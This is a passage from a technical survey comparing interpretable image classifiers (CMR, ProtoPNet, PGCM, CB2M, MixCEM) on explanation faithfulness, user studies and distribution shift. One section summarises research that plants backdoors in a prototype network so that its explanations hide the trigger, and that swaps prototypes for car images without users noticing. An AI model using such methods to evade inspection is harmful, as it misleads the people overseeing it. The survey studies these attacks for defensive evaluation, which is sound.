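CMR's explanation is the most precise about what counts, since the rule lists each concept it requires. The full rule is longer than the printed one because Debot and colleagues leave negated concepts out of their printed bird rules, so every concept that the printed rule does not mention must be false. The rule also marks "hooked seabird bill" as irrelevant, which is odd for an albatross. Training may have left this concept out because the encoder predicts it unreliably.

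Pictures have an advantage when the label depends on something that isn't among the named concepts. Suppose most albatrosses in the training data stand in grass and the network has learned to use the grass. Memory Wrap might then retrieve birds in grass, and ProtoPNet might draw one of its boxes around a patch of grass. A careful user could notice the grass in either case. The CMR explanation would still list a white throat and a white belly, because "grass" is not one of its concepts. The grass could affect the label through the concept encoder or the selector without appearing in the rule.

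Chen and colleagues found background patches among their prototypes. The training patches closest to a background prototype usually come from several species, while those closest to a useful prototype mostly come from one, so ProtoPNet can remove background prototypes automatically. This check would miss grass that appears with only one species.

### What each memory stores, compares and requires

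The table compares the five models by how they retrieve and use their entries.

| Model | What it stores | Where it computes similarity | Does the entry alone fix the output? | What a user can edit | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Wrap | Training photographs, drawn at random | Embeddings of whole images | No. A neural network combines several entries with the input's embedding | The pool of photographs, in principle | Classes |
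| ProtoPNet | Embeddings of image patches | Embeddings of patches | No. The output is a weighted sum over many entries | Prototypes and weights, in principle | Classes |
| CMR | Logic rules | Nowhere. A neural network scores the memory slots | No. The rule also needs the concept values, and the label depends on the weights of all rules | Rules and the role of each concept | Classes and concepts |
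| PGCM | Pictures of image parts with their concepts | Embeddings of parts | Only the part's concepts, and only if one entry has most of the weight | Pictures and their concepts | Classes, concepts and sometimes part outlines |
| CB2M | Encodings of mistakes with corrections | Encodings from the concept encoder | Only the corrected concepts | Corrections | Classes, concepts and corrections |

No single entry determines the label in any of the five models, so an explanation that shows only the top entry is always incomplete, though what it omits varies by model. For CMR with hard concepts, a user who has the concept values, the rules and the selector's weights can recompute the label by hand. A user can do the same for ProtoPNet with all the similarities and weights, though the calculation is longer. Memory Wrap ends in a neural network, as did PGCM in its experiments, and this last step is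 too complex to follow by hand.

The main drawback of the concept-based models is that they need concept labels. ProtoPNet can learn from photographs labeled only with species names, although its best results used photographs cropped around the bird with rectangles supplied in the data set. On uncropped photographs, single networks reached between 72.7% and 75.7% accuracy. The bird version of CMR also needs values for 112 concepts. Colamonaco and colleagues consider this requirement less serious than it seems because a model trained on both images and text could supply the concept labels, though the meaning of the concepts would then depend partly on another neural network.

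Concept labels allow more specific edits. A user who finds a misleading photograph in Memory Wrap or a bad patch in ProtoPNet could remove it, but could not make the model use the wing but ignore its colour. In CMR, a user can do this by setting "grey wings" to irrelevant in a rule. In PGCM, a user can keep a picture and change one of its concepts.

### CMR's advantages over prototypes

Debot and colleagues claim that CMR has two main advantages over prototype networks. One is that its entries consist of concepts people can understand, whereas an image prototype can remain unclear to the user. The other is that CMR determines the label by evaluating a rule, whereas a prototype network relies only on proximity to a prototype.

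The first claim is true of the entries themselves, as long as the concepts mean what their names suggest. A user who sees only a picture of a white belly might think it is about the belly's shape, and the name "white belly" prevents that mistake. Ma and colleagues show more pictures, which reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it. PGCM partly combines the two forms of explanation, because users can check the names against the pictures and use the names to know what to look for in them.

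The second claim compares CMR's most readable step with ProtoPNet's least readable one. Both models apply a simple calculation to numbers from a neural network. In ProtoPNet's woodpecker example, a person can verify the final multiplication and addition but not why the head scored 6.499. Similarly, a person cannot verify why CMR's selector gave a rule most of the weight.

CMR has a clear advantage over ProtoPNet because people can prove more about its behavior before using it, unless its rulebook contains an empty rule. For example, people can't prove from ProtoPNet's prototypes that it never predicts a particular species for a bird without a white belly, because good matches for the head and wings can still raise that species' score enough despite a poor match for the belly.

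The comparison does not support Debot and colleagues' claim that the interpretability of the selector depends fully on that of the learned rules. The rules "white belly" and "white belly and not grey wings" are both readable, but they give different answers for a white-bellied bird with grey wings, and a reader cannot tell from them which one the selector will choose.

In one respect, retrieval is harder to examine in CMR than in the image-based models. ProtoPNet compares image patches with the content of each prototype, so people can look up which patches lie closest to a prototype. When Chen and colleagues did this for three prototypes, they found the heads of black-footed albatrosses, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers and the feet of a gull. Such a search lets the user test a guess about the similarity, though it does not explain it. CMR's selector scores slots without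 comparing the input with the rules in them. A user could still collect the photographs for which it chooses each rule and look for a pattern, but the rule might not describe that pattern.

A model could make both the entries and their retrieval readable by comparing named concepts instead of embeddings, much as classical case-based systems compare attributes. For the albatross, it might choose the stored bird that matches it on the most concepts and list the concepts on which they differ. Such a model would lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, as in the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, where CMR did well only because its selector had access to the images.

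## Tests of whether the displayed cases explain the prediction

Each model explained its label for the Laysan albatross by showing a few stored items. Such an explanation can fail even if every item is readable. The displayed case may not determine the output, because the model also used entries that the user never saw. Even if it does, it may resemble the input in a way nobody expects. An explanation with neither problem may still not help a person decide whether to accept the label.

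These problems need different tests. Arithmetic can show whether a case determines the output. Testing the resemblance requires changing the images or the prototypes, and only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them. The main studies used prototype networks, ordinary networks and a bottleneck model without a memory, so their results apply only partly to CMR, PGCM and CB2M.

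### How many prototypes guarantee a label

ProtoPNet adds up similarities to all its prototypes but shows the user only the highest few. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) examines when such a short list is enough to guarantee the prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input such that any other input with the same facts gets the same label. For images, these facts are usually the values of certain pixels. Soria and colleagues use similarities to prototypes instead. Their explanations are "latent" because the similarities belong to the network's internal representation.

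The example is a network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. The names in the table are only for the reader, because the network has no concepts.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
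| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor scores 47 and the royal penguin 115. If the user sees only the top prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. But another photograph could also score 8 for that beak while scoring 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for its neck patch. The emperor would then win with 137, and the user would still see the royal penguin's beak as the explanation.

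One can check a list by looking for the worst case. Prototypes outside the list can have any similarity from 0 to the lowest value on it. If the list contains only the royal beak, the three prototypes that favour the emperor could all reach 8 and the crest could be 0, which gives the emperor 216 and the royal penguin 120. Adding the neck patch, which has a similarity of 3, limits the remaining prototypes to 3. In the worst case the emperor now gets 81 and the royal penguin 95, so these two prototypes guarantee "royal penguin". The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but it belongs in the explanation because its low similarity shows that this evidence is weak.

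Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on seven data sets, starting with ten prototypes per class. For each image, they added prototypes to the explanation in order of similarity until no other class could have the highest score. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed.

| Data | Prototypes at the start | Needed for correct labels | Needed for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | – |
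| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading, because ten prototypes are usually too few. This is convincing for birds and flowers, but car photographs need 12.3 prototypes on average, so many of them could need fewer than ten.

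The guarantee is also stricter than most users would need, because the worst case can include combinations of similarities that no photograph has, such as a patch closely matching two prototypes that are far apart. A second version of the method therefore uses the triangle inequality. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. Fixing one similarity therefore limits many others. For CIFAR-10, where each image has a single patch, this reduced the average number of similarities for correct labels from 36.9 to 6.6.

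It helped less with birds. Each bird photograph has 49 patches, which makes 98,000 pairs of a patch and a prototype. Explaining a correct label took about 671 pairs on average, and explaining a wrong one took all 98,000. Soria and colleagues see these sizes as a finding about prototype networks, not a fault of their method. They also suggest that an unusually long explanation could serve as a warning that the label is wrong.

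Soria and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet, but the same reasoning gives a much shorter guarantee for CMR. With hard concepts, a rule with more than half of the selector's weight determines the label regardless of the other rules, because the prediction is above one half if the rule holds and below one half if it fails. The concept values, that rule and its weight are therefore enough to guarantee the label. In PGCM, a prototype with most of the weight can determine only the concepts of its own image part, not the label. A display that omits the weight gives no guarantee in either model, because the user cannot tell whether the top entry has 90% of the weight or 30%.

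### Tracing an ordinary network back to its training cases

An ordinary network has no memory to display, but its decisions may still be expressible as sums over training cases. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, compare such sums with case-based decision theory, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1995. According to this theory, people judge an action by its results in past cases, and relevant cases count for more:

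U(x, a) = Σᵢ ωᵢ(x) · rᵢ(a)

Here rᵢ(a) is the return of action a in case i, and ωᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is the relevance of that case to the present situation x.

To obtain a similar sum from a network, Yan and colleagues take the embedding φ(x) from its last hidden layer and fit a linear formula that predicts the returns of each action from the embedding. The score from a linear fit is always a weighted sum of the training returns. In the basic version of the method, the weight of case i is

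αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x), with G = Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

Suppose each embedding is a single number: 1, 2 and −1 for three training cases, and 3 for the new input. Then G is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the weights are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. If an action had returns of 2, 4 and 1 in these cases, its score is 1 + 4 − 0.5 = 4.5. The third case lowers the action's score even though the action had a positive return there. People would not reason from a past case this way, so Yan and colleagues allow a case-based interpretation only if no weight is negative.

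Yan and colleagues tested small networks on an artificial task with known past cases and on three tasks with real inputs and constructed returns: bidding in an electricity market, approving loans and setting credit limits. The fitted formula chose the same action as the network 99.2% of the time for bidding, 98.3% for loans and 95.3% for credit. They also prove that the two must agree whenever the formula's score for its best action exceeds its score for the next best by more than twice the largest difference between the formula's scores and the network's. Between 80% and 96% of the inputs in the three tasks met this condition.

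The case-based interpretation failed much more clearly. All 250 bidding inputs checked had negative weights, which made up about 44% of the weights on average. Every input checked in the artificial task also had negative weights, even though a case-based rule had generated the data. A network can therefore learn to make the same choices as a case-based reasoner without weighing the cases the way that reasoner would.

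A short list of cases can be misleading. In one bidding decision, the low bid led the medium bid by 7.99, and Yan and colleagues list three cases that support the low bid and three that oppose it. Together, these six contribute −0.70 to the lead, so someone who saw only them would expect the medium bid to win. The other 13,426 training cases contributed 8.70. In the artificial task, removing the ten strongest supporting cases and refitting the formula had no clear effect on the lead, and no clearly greater effect than removing random cases. Yan and colleagues reply that their sums describe the original fit, whereas refitting also changes the weights. This is reasonable, but it means that users cannot tell from a case's contribution what would have happened without that case.

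The results support only a weak version of the title's claim that networks preserve case structure. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, such a sum of case contributions exists for any embedding, even an untrained network's. Their better evidence comes from the artificial task, where scores from the trained embedding matched the network's almost perfectly and those from an untrained one did not. But a close match is expected, because the network's own output layer is also a linear formula over the trained embedding. The contributions of individual cases matched the reference less well, with a correlation of 0.60. Influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a model's output, had a correlation of about zero, but the reference multiplies relevance by return, which favours the new method.

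None of these networks had a concept-based memory. In CMR and PGCM, the softmax rules out negative weights, and CMR's rulebook for a question is usually short enough to show in full. Showing only part of the list is a bigger problem for PGCM, because the other prototypes can together outweigh the one shown, as in the red cube example.

### Birds that match cars

ProtoPNet and its successors show users a picture for each prototype, and users naturally assume they can see why it matches. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested this assumption in *Birds look like cars* using ProtoViT, a newer part-prototype network. They trained it to recognise the bird species in CUB, replaced its prototypes with the pieces of car photographs whose embeddings matched best, and trained it a little further. In a milder version, they took the replacements from photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB. The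 table shows accuracy on birds for three versions of the underlying image network.

| Image network | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the two larger networks, ProtoViT lost at most 2.5 percentage points of accuracy when its prototypes came from images of cars. It recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Other prototypes matched black wings with black car doors, or orange feathers with orange paint. A person can guess from these matches that colour matters, though Baniecki and Biecek warn that such guesses only approximate what the network has learned.

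The experiment shows that high accuracy is not evidence that the pictures mean what a reader thinks they mean, since a piece of a car can have nearly the same embedding as a piece of a bird. Baniecki and Biecek go further and argue that prototype networks are not interpretable at all. Their experiment is weaker evidence for that claim, because they had full access to the network and searched for cars that would fit, while normal training takes the prototypes from photographs of the right species. Still, few people would notice a picture of the wrong species as readily as a car among the birds, and replacing the prototypes with pictures of the wrong species lowered the accuracy of DeiT-Small and CaiT-XXS-24 by less than two points.

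PGCM was not part of this test. It re-encodes every displayed picture as a safeguard, but that would not prevent such a replacement, because the altered ProtoViT also uses the embeddings of the car pieces it displays. PGCM's concept names would help more, because a reader can easily see that a headlight listed under "white belly" is wrong but has no name to check an unnamed prototype against.

### Explanations that hide the cause

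Baniecki and Biecek also studied backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone who controls the training can build into a network. The network works normally until an image contains a particular small mark, and then it predicts a different label. An accurate explanation would point to the mark. They trained PIP-Net, another prototype network, so that its explanation for a marked image either stayed almost the same as it would be without the mark or pointed to convincing but irrelevant evidence.

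The experiments used photographs of skin lesions and x-rays of bones. When the explanation stayed almost the same, the mark changed the label in 75% to 91% of images, depending on the data and the underlying network. When the explanation showed irrelevant evidence, the mark changed the label in 78% to 97%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0 to 6.4 percentage points. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand did not reveal the backdoor, because the images used to illustrate them contained no marks. Any model whose users rely on inspecting its memory in advance could have the same problem.

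Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. They argue that a fixed list of concepts leaves less room for shortcuts and that people can compare named concepts with the image. They did not test attacks on a bottleneck model, but they call for research that does. Their argument is strongest for hard concepts without a sidechannel. In CMR, a different choice of rule can change the label while every displayed concept stays correct, so comparing the concepts with the image would not be enough to detect the change.

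Defenders of prototype networks treat such results as problems to solve. Hoffmann and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that small deliberate changes to an image, or image compression, can mislead ProtoPNet. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025), Hoffmann's group wanted to raise awareness of these problems, not to dispute the approach. Saralajew and colleagues have developed a way to prove that certain prototype classifiers withstand small changes. Baniecki and Biecek themselves suggest ProtoPDebug, which lets people correct a network's prototypes, as a possible defence.

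### Measuring prototypes without human judges

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, in which classes can share prototypes, using 22 measures of interpretability. They developed 13 of these themselves. To measure stability, for example, they slightly change an image's brightness, contrast and colours, add noise, blur it and compress it. They then calculate how much the similarity s to a prototype changes:

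change = |s(original) − s(altered)| / s(original)

If the similarity falls from 4 to 3, the change is 25%. Other measures check whether the prototypes for an image respond to different places, whether the highlighted region contains the pixels that matter, and how much of that region is background.

The simplest measure is the number of active prototypes per image. A prototype is active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest one. The table gives averages over four runs. The last two columns are for NICO, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals.

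| Network | Birds, accuracy | Birds, active | Cars, accuracy | Cars, active | Animals, accuracy | Animals, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 1,348 | 82.6 | 1,198 | 90.0 | 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 168 | 83.3 | 170 | 89.9 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 68 | 85.8 | 69 | 91.4 | 71 |

For an average bird image, two thirds of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are active. The explanation is shorter than this suggests, because 99.3% of the weights in the network's last layer are practically zero. Each species therefore has only about 14 prototypes with a noticeable weight, and these are enough to recompute its score.

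PIP-Net did best overall. Its prototypes were the least sensitive to the small changes and responded to clearly separate places in an image. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that it learns distinct, meaningful parts of objects. The measures are better evidence that the parts are distinct than that they are meaningful, because a prototype can respond consistently to one place even if people cannot tell what it represents. Stability under changes in blur and brightness also does not protect against deliberate manipulation, since Baniecki and Biecek hid their backdoors in PIP-Net.

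The study also examined ProtoPNet's procedure for removing background prototypes. After the removal, accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which Schlinge and colleagues take as a sign that these prototypes play a significant role. But results varied by more than this between single runs, and accuracy on the animal photographs rose slightly.

ProtoPNet's poor results may partly reflect how Schlinge and colleagues trained it. They used the same general set-up for all three networks, expecting lower accuracy than in the original studies, to test whether the networks stay interpretable when training is not ideal. They also calculated most measures of prototype quality only for each image's five most similar prototypes, the ones a user would see. None of the three networks stores concepts with its prototypes.

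### Whether explanations help people decide

Earlier user studies focused on how people interpret images. HIVE, a large 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, compared prototype networks with Grad-CAM, a post hoc method that highlights important regions of an image. Baniecki and Biecek cite it for its findings on confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, a person told that two patches look alike will usually find something they have in common. Soria and colleagues, by contrast, cite a 2023 user study by Davoodi and colleagues as evidence that people can interpret prototypes.

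Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concepts lead to better decisions. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In a second, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The bottleneck model had no memory. It predicted six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and computed the label from them with a linear formula.

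The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups:

- no help from the model
- the model's label only
- the label and the six concept predictions
- the label and the concept predictions, which participants could change to see how the label responded

All participants classified ten items and never learned whether their answers were right. In the three groups that received help, the model's label was correct for eight items and wrong for two.

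Without help, participants classified 76% of the emails correctly. This rose to 81% with the model's label and to 83% in both groups that also saw concepts. All three kinds of help improved accuracy significantly, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The model alone would have scored 80%, so participants who saw its concepts did only slightly better than if they had always accepted its label.

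The concepts were more useful when the model was wrong, which is when an explanation should help most. For these emails, participants who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw fixed concept predictions were right 68% of the time. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). Only two emails in ten had a wrong label, so a difference of 13 percentage points on those adds only 2.6 points to overall accuracy. The overall figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right.

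Participants who could change concepts mainly changed those that the model had predicted wrongly, which is how concept interventions are supposed to work. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that bottleneck models can improve decisions more than a label alone can, but only if people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and actively use the option to change them. They add that wrong concept predictions may reduce trust in the model. The condition about active use should be treated with some caution because participants chose whether to change concepts, and those who did may have been more careful from the start.

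These results suggest that readable concepts can help people reject wrong labels, which is encouraging for CMR, PGCM and CB2M. But participants had an easier task than users of these models would. They saw six concepts, whereas CMR's bird rules draw on 112. The model in the experiments also had no selector, so changing a concept had a simple effect on the label. In CMR, correcting a concept can make a correct label wrong, as with the green apple, and a user might wrongly conclude that the correction was a mistake.

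HIVE compared prototypes with highlighted pixels, and Bogani and colleagues compared different amounts of information about concepts, so neither study shows whether people decide better with a rule or with a stored example. A direct comparison could show two groups the same photographs, giving one group CMR's rule and the other PGCM's pictures. The photographs would include some that both models get wrong, and the researchers would count how often each group accepts a wrong label.

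## What happens when the data change

The entries in a memory come from past data, and later inputs may differ from those data. A bird classifier that learned from sharp daylight photographs may have to label blurred ones taken at dusk. Such a distribution shift can lead to a wrong label in four ways:

- The concept encoder predicts the wrong concepts. For example, a white belly looks grey at dusk.
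- The selector picks the wrong entry even though the concepts are right.
- No stored entry fits, for example because the training data did not include this species.
- A stored rule no longer holds. H-CMR learned from photographs of horses that something with a long neck has hooves, which is false for swans.

A user can notice a wrong concept by looking at the photograph, and an outdated rule by reading it. It is harder to notice that the model has chosen the wrong entry. A missing entry may be the hardest to notice, because many models display the nearest entry anyway.

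The main experiments on CMR and PGCM dealt with missing concepts, edited memories and wrong annotations, so most of the direct evidence on distribution shift comes from CB2M and from models without a concept-based memory.

### A softmax always picks an entry

Suppose a memory scores each entry by its negative distance from the input, so closer entries score higher. The table shows the weights a softmax gives to three entries, A, B and C.

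| Input | Scores | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −2, −12, −12 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Unfamiliar | −50, −60, −60 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The unfamiliar input is 25 times as far from A as the familiar one, but A gets the same weight. Subtracting a number k from every score multiplies every exponential by exp(−k), and this factor cancels:

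exp(sⱼ − k) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ − k) = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

In the example, k is 48. A weight of 0.9999 shows only that A fits much better than B and C, and A may still fit very poorly.

CB2M compares the distance itself with a threshold. With a threshold of 5, it would reuse the correction stored in A for the familiar input and apply no correction to the unfamiliar one. This avoids a bad correction but does not make the label reliable, because the task predictor then uses the encoder's own concepts, which may be wrong. The threshold helps only if the encoder places unfamiliar inputs far from the stored ones.

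CMR has a different, partial safeguard. Its softmax always gives some rule the most weight, but the photograph may not satisfy that rule. CMR makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each species, so the output can be "no" for all of them when the bird's species is unknown. An empty rule removes this safeguard because every photograph satisfies it. PGCM describes every image part with the concepts of its stored pictures, however little those pictures resemble the part.

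### Corrections collected after the change

Steinmann and colleagues tested CB2M on a confounder, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but not in use. The model had to classify coloured handwritten digits as odd or even, and colour was correlated with the digit in the training data but not in the test data. They call this data set C-MNIST, but it is not the C-MNIST on which Debot and colleagues tested CMR. In another experiment, they trained the model on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

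The table shows accuracy in per cent. The rows for corrected images cover only the images to which CB2M applied a stored correction.

| Test images | Concepts, without memory | Concepts, with memory | Labels, without memory | Labels, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, corrected images | 82.2 | 95.5 | 20.1 | 85.9 |
| Coloured digits, all images | 87.1 | 88.4 | 68.6 | 74.9 |
| House numbers, corrected images | 63.1 | 87.3 | 39.9 | 60.8 |
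| House numbers, all images | 68.0 | 75.3 | 51.0 | 57.3 |

In both experiments, the memory contained corrections from the new kind of data. For the coloured digits, they came from a tenth of the original test set, where colour no longer indicated the digit, and the other nine tenths served as test images. For the house numbers, they came from a fifth of SVHN's training images. The results therefore show how well corrections made after a shift carry over to further images of the same kind, but not whether CB2M withstands a shift that nobody has noticed.

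On the coloured digits, the stored corrections transferred well, but only to few images. CB2M changed the concepts of about a tenth of the images, and 73% of the model's mistakes received no correction. Fine-tuning the network on the data behind the corrections worked much better when it ran for enough passes. Label accuracy was 70.6% after one pass through these data and 88.1% after five. A misleading colour can affect almost any image, including the many that are not close to a stored mistake. Still, a quarter of the stored corrections was enough for some improvement.

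The concept accuracy of 87.1% overstates how well the encoder recognized digits. Each image has ten concepts, one per digit, and mistaking one digit for another makes only two of them wrong. If the encoder always predicted exactly one digit, it identified the digit correctly in only about 36% of the images. By the same calculation, the memory raised this to 42% and fine-tuning to 75%.

The encoder failed more visibly on the house numbers. A model that always predicts exactly one digit and is always wrong still gets 80% of the concepts right. The encoder got 68.0% right, so it must have often predicted several digits for one image, a contradiction that a user would notice.

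The reused corrections were also often wrong. Assuming each correction set exactly one digit to true, that digit was right for about 37% of the corrected house numbers, compared with 78% of the corrected coloured digits. The encoder had learned only from handwriting, so it probably gave similar encodings to house numbers with different digits. CB2M then found a stored mistake within the threshold, but its correction was for a different digit.

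The improved accuracy on house numbers, 57.3%, is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, although Steinmann and colleagues describe the improvement as great. It also required many corrections. The model mislabels about half of all house numbers, so a fifth of SVHN's training images would supply corrections for about a tenth of the training set. They do not report how well fine-tuning would have done with the same images.

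### Detecting confident mistakes

The usual sign of a mistake is a low probability for the most likely class. A confounder, such as a misleading colour, makes this sign less useful because it can make the model confident about the wrong digit. On the coloured digits, using the class probability to detect mistakes gave an area under the ROC curve of 65.7, where guessing scores 50. CB2M, which flags inputs close to stored mistakes, reached 83.4.

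Steinmann and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference with birds. They added a small coloured patch to a corner of each training photograph, using the same colour throughout each species, and left the test photographs unchanged. CB2M reached 85.1 and the class probability 77.4. Without the patches, the two methods had performed about equally well.

CB2M had an advantage in this comparison because its memory contained mistakes on data without the confounder. The other method could use such data to choose a better decision threshold, but this would not change its score, because the area under the ROC curve depends only on how a method ranks the inputs, not on the threshold.

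Better detection of mistakes also led to only slightly better labels. When Steinmann and colleagues simulated corrections for the coloured digits that each method had flagged, CB2M achieved 89.7% of the possible improvement, and flagging by class probability achieved 87.3%. Choosing images at random achieved 60.0%, which suggests that a person would have had to check more than half of all images. Even a weak method finds most of the mistakes with that many checks.

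### Why corrected concepts can stop helping

People can often still recognise the concepts in a noisy photograph and correct the model's predictions of them. In a plain bottleneck model, correcting all the concepts completely undoes the effect of the noise, because the task predictor then receives the same values as for a clear photograph. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) shows that in many newer models, correcting all the concepts does not completely undo the effect.

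One of these is the Concept Embedding Model (CEM). For each concept, it computes two embeddings from the photograph x, one for "true" and one for "false", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability p:

ĉ = p · c⁺(x) + (1 − p) · c⁻(x)

If a person corrects the concept to true, p becomes 1 and only c⁺(x) remains. But c⁺(x) still depends on the photograph, and for a noisy photograph it may contain numbers unlike those the task predictor was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

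As a simplified example, suppose the embedding for "has stripes" consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The second holds other information from the photograph and normally lies between −1 and 1. The task predictor predicts "zebra" if the sum of the two exceeds 0.5. In one photograph of a zebra, noise hides the stripes and pushes the second number to −3. When a person corrects the concept, the first number becomes 1, but the sum is −2, so the label is still wrong. A plain bottleneck model, which has only the first number, would predict "zebra" after the same correction.

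Designers accept this risk because the additional information helps when the concept list is incomplete. The table gives label accuracy on unaltered photographs of birds and other animals, with all the concepts and with a random selection. MixCEM is the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter of them | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth of them |
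|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck model | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

With a quarter of the concepts, CEM is 18 percentage points more accurate than the plain model at identifying birds. On noisy photographs, however, CEM stays well below its usual accuracy even after a person has corrected every concept. The plain model's accuracy on noisy photographs rises with each correction until it matches its accuracy on clear ones.

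Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrections. Whatever the test data, a model should do at least as well after a correction as the best possible classifier that receives only the corrected concepts, without the photograph.

### Reducing the leak when the encoder is uncertain

MixCEM gives each concept a fixed pair of embeddings, c̄⁺ and c̄⁻, which are the same for all photographs, and adds a part r that depends on the photograph:

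c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

The embedding for "false" has the same form. H(p), the entropy of the concept's predicted probability p, measures uncertainty. It is 0 if the encoder is certain and 1 if p is 0.5. The photograph's contribution is therefore multiplied by 0.92 if p is 0.99, by 0.53 if p is 0.9, and by 0.03 if p is 0.6.

In the zebra example, suppose the encoder, because of the noise, gives stripes a probability of 0.6. MixCEM would shrink the second number from −3 to about −0.09. After the correction, the sum is 0.91 and the label is "zebra".

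Training also prepares MixCEM to work without the photograph's contribution. It removes this contribution for randomly chosen concepts and rewards the model for predicting the label from only the fixed embeddings and the true concepts.

To test the models, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned random pixels black or white and then corrected concepts in random order. Among the models that can handle incomplete concept lists, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard. It fell short on a set of everyday photographs and briefly on faces, two data sets with unreliable concept labels. Its greatest advantage was on the animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, where it improved on CEM by up to about 48% and on a version of CEM trained with simulated corrections by up to about 41%. MixCEM also responded better to corrections after other changes to the images, such as blurring.

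Without corrections, MixCEM's accuracy falls sharply on noisy images. With a quarter of the bird concepts and noise in 5% of the pixels, it identified 29.7% of the species correctly, compared with 24.1% for CEM. Both models reached about 74% on clear photographs.

The mechanism depends on the encoder becoming less certain when the photographs change. Noise did make it less certain, but the coloured digits suggest that a confounder can leave it confident and wrong. MixCEM would then let the misleading information through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested a confounder using a version of the bird photographs in which the background was correlated with the species during training. When only some of the concepts were available, MixCEM did better than the other models. When all were available and nobody corrected them, a model with fixed embeddings and no contribution from the photograph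 did better. The researchers attribute both models' good results to the fixed embeddings, so this experiment gives little evidence about how well the uncertainty factor handles confident mistakes.

Every model that relies on corrections is also limited by what an expert can see. If a photograph is too dark for even an expert to tell the colour of the belly, nobody can correct that concept.

### CMR's selector on unfamiliar photographs

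Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not include CMR in their comparison, so whether it has the same weakness is a matter of inference from its design. After a person has corrected all the concepts to their true values c, CMR with hard concepts predicts

p(y = 1 | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · 1[c satisfies rule s]

Correcting the concepts can change whether a rule is satisfied but not the weight the selector gives it, because the selector usually takes the photograph as its input, not the concepts. Suppose CMR's rules for apples are "red and not square" and "not red and not square". On clear photographs of red apples, the selector gives the first rule a weight of 0.85. On photographs taken at dusk, the weight falls to 0.3. Even if a person confirms that the apple is red and not square, the prediction is 0.3 and the label is "not apple".

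In principle, the effect could be as large as in CEM. Debot and colleagues proved that three suitable rules let the selector produce any label, whatever the concepts are, and their proof makes no assumption about the photographs. With such a rulebook, a shift that changed the selector's output could reverse any label while every displayed concept stayed correct.

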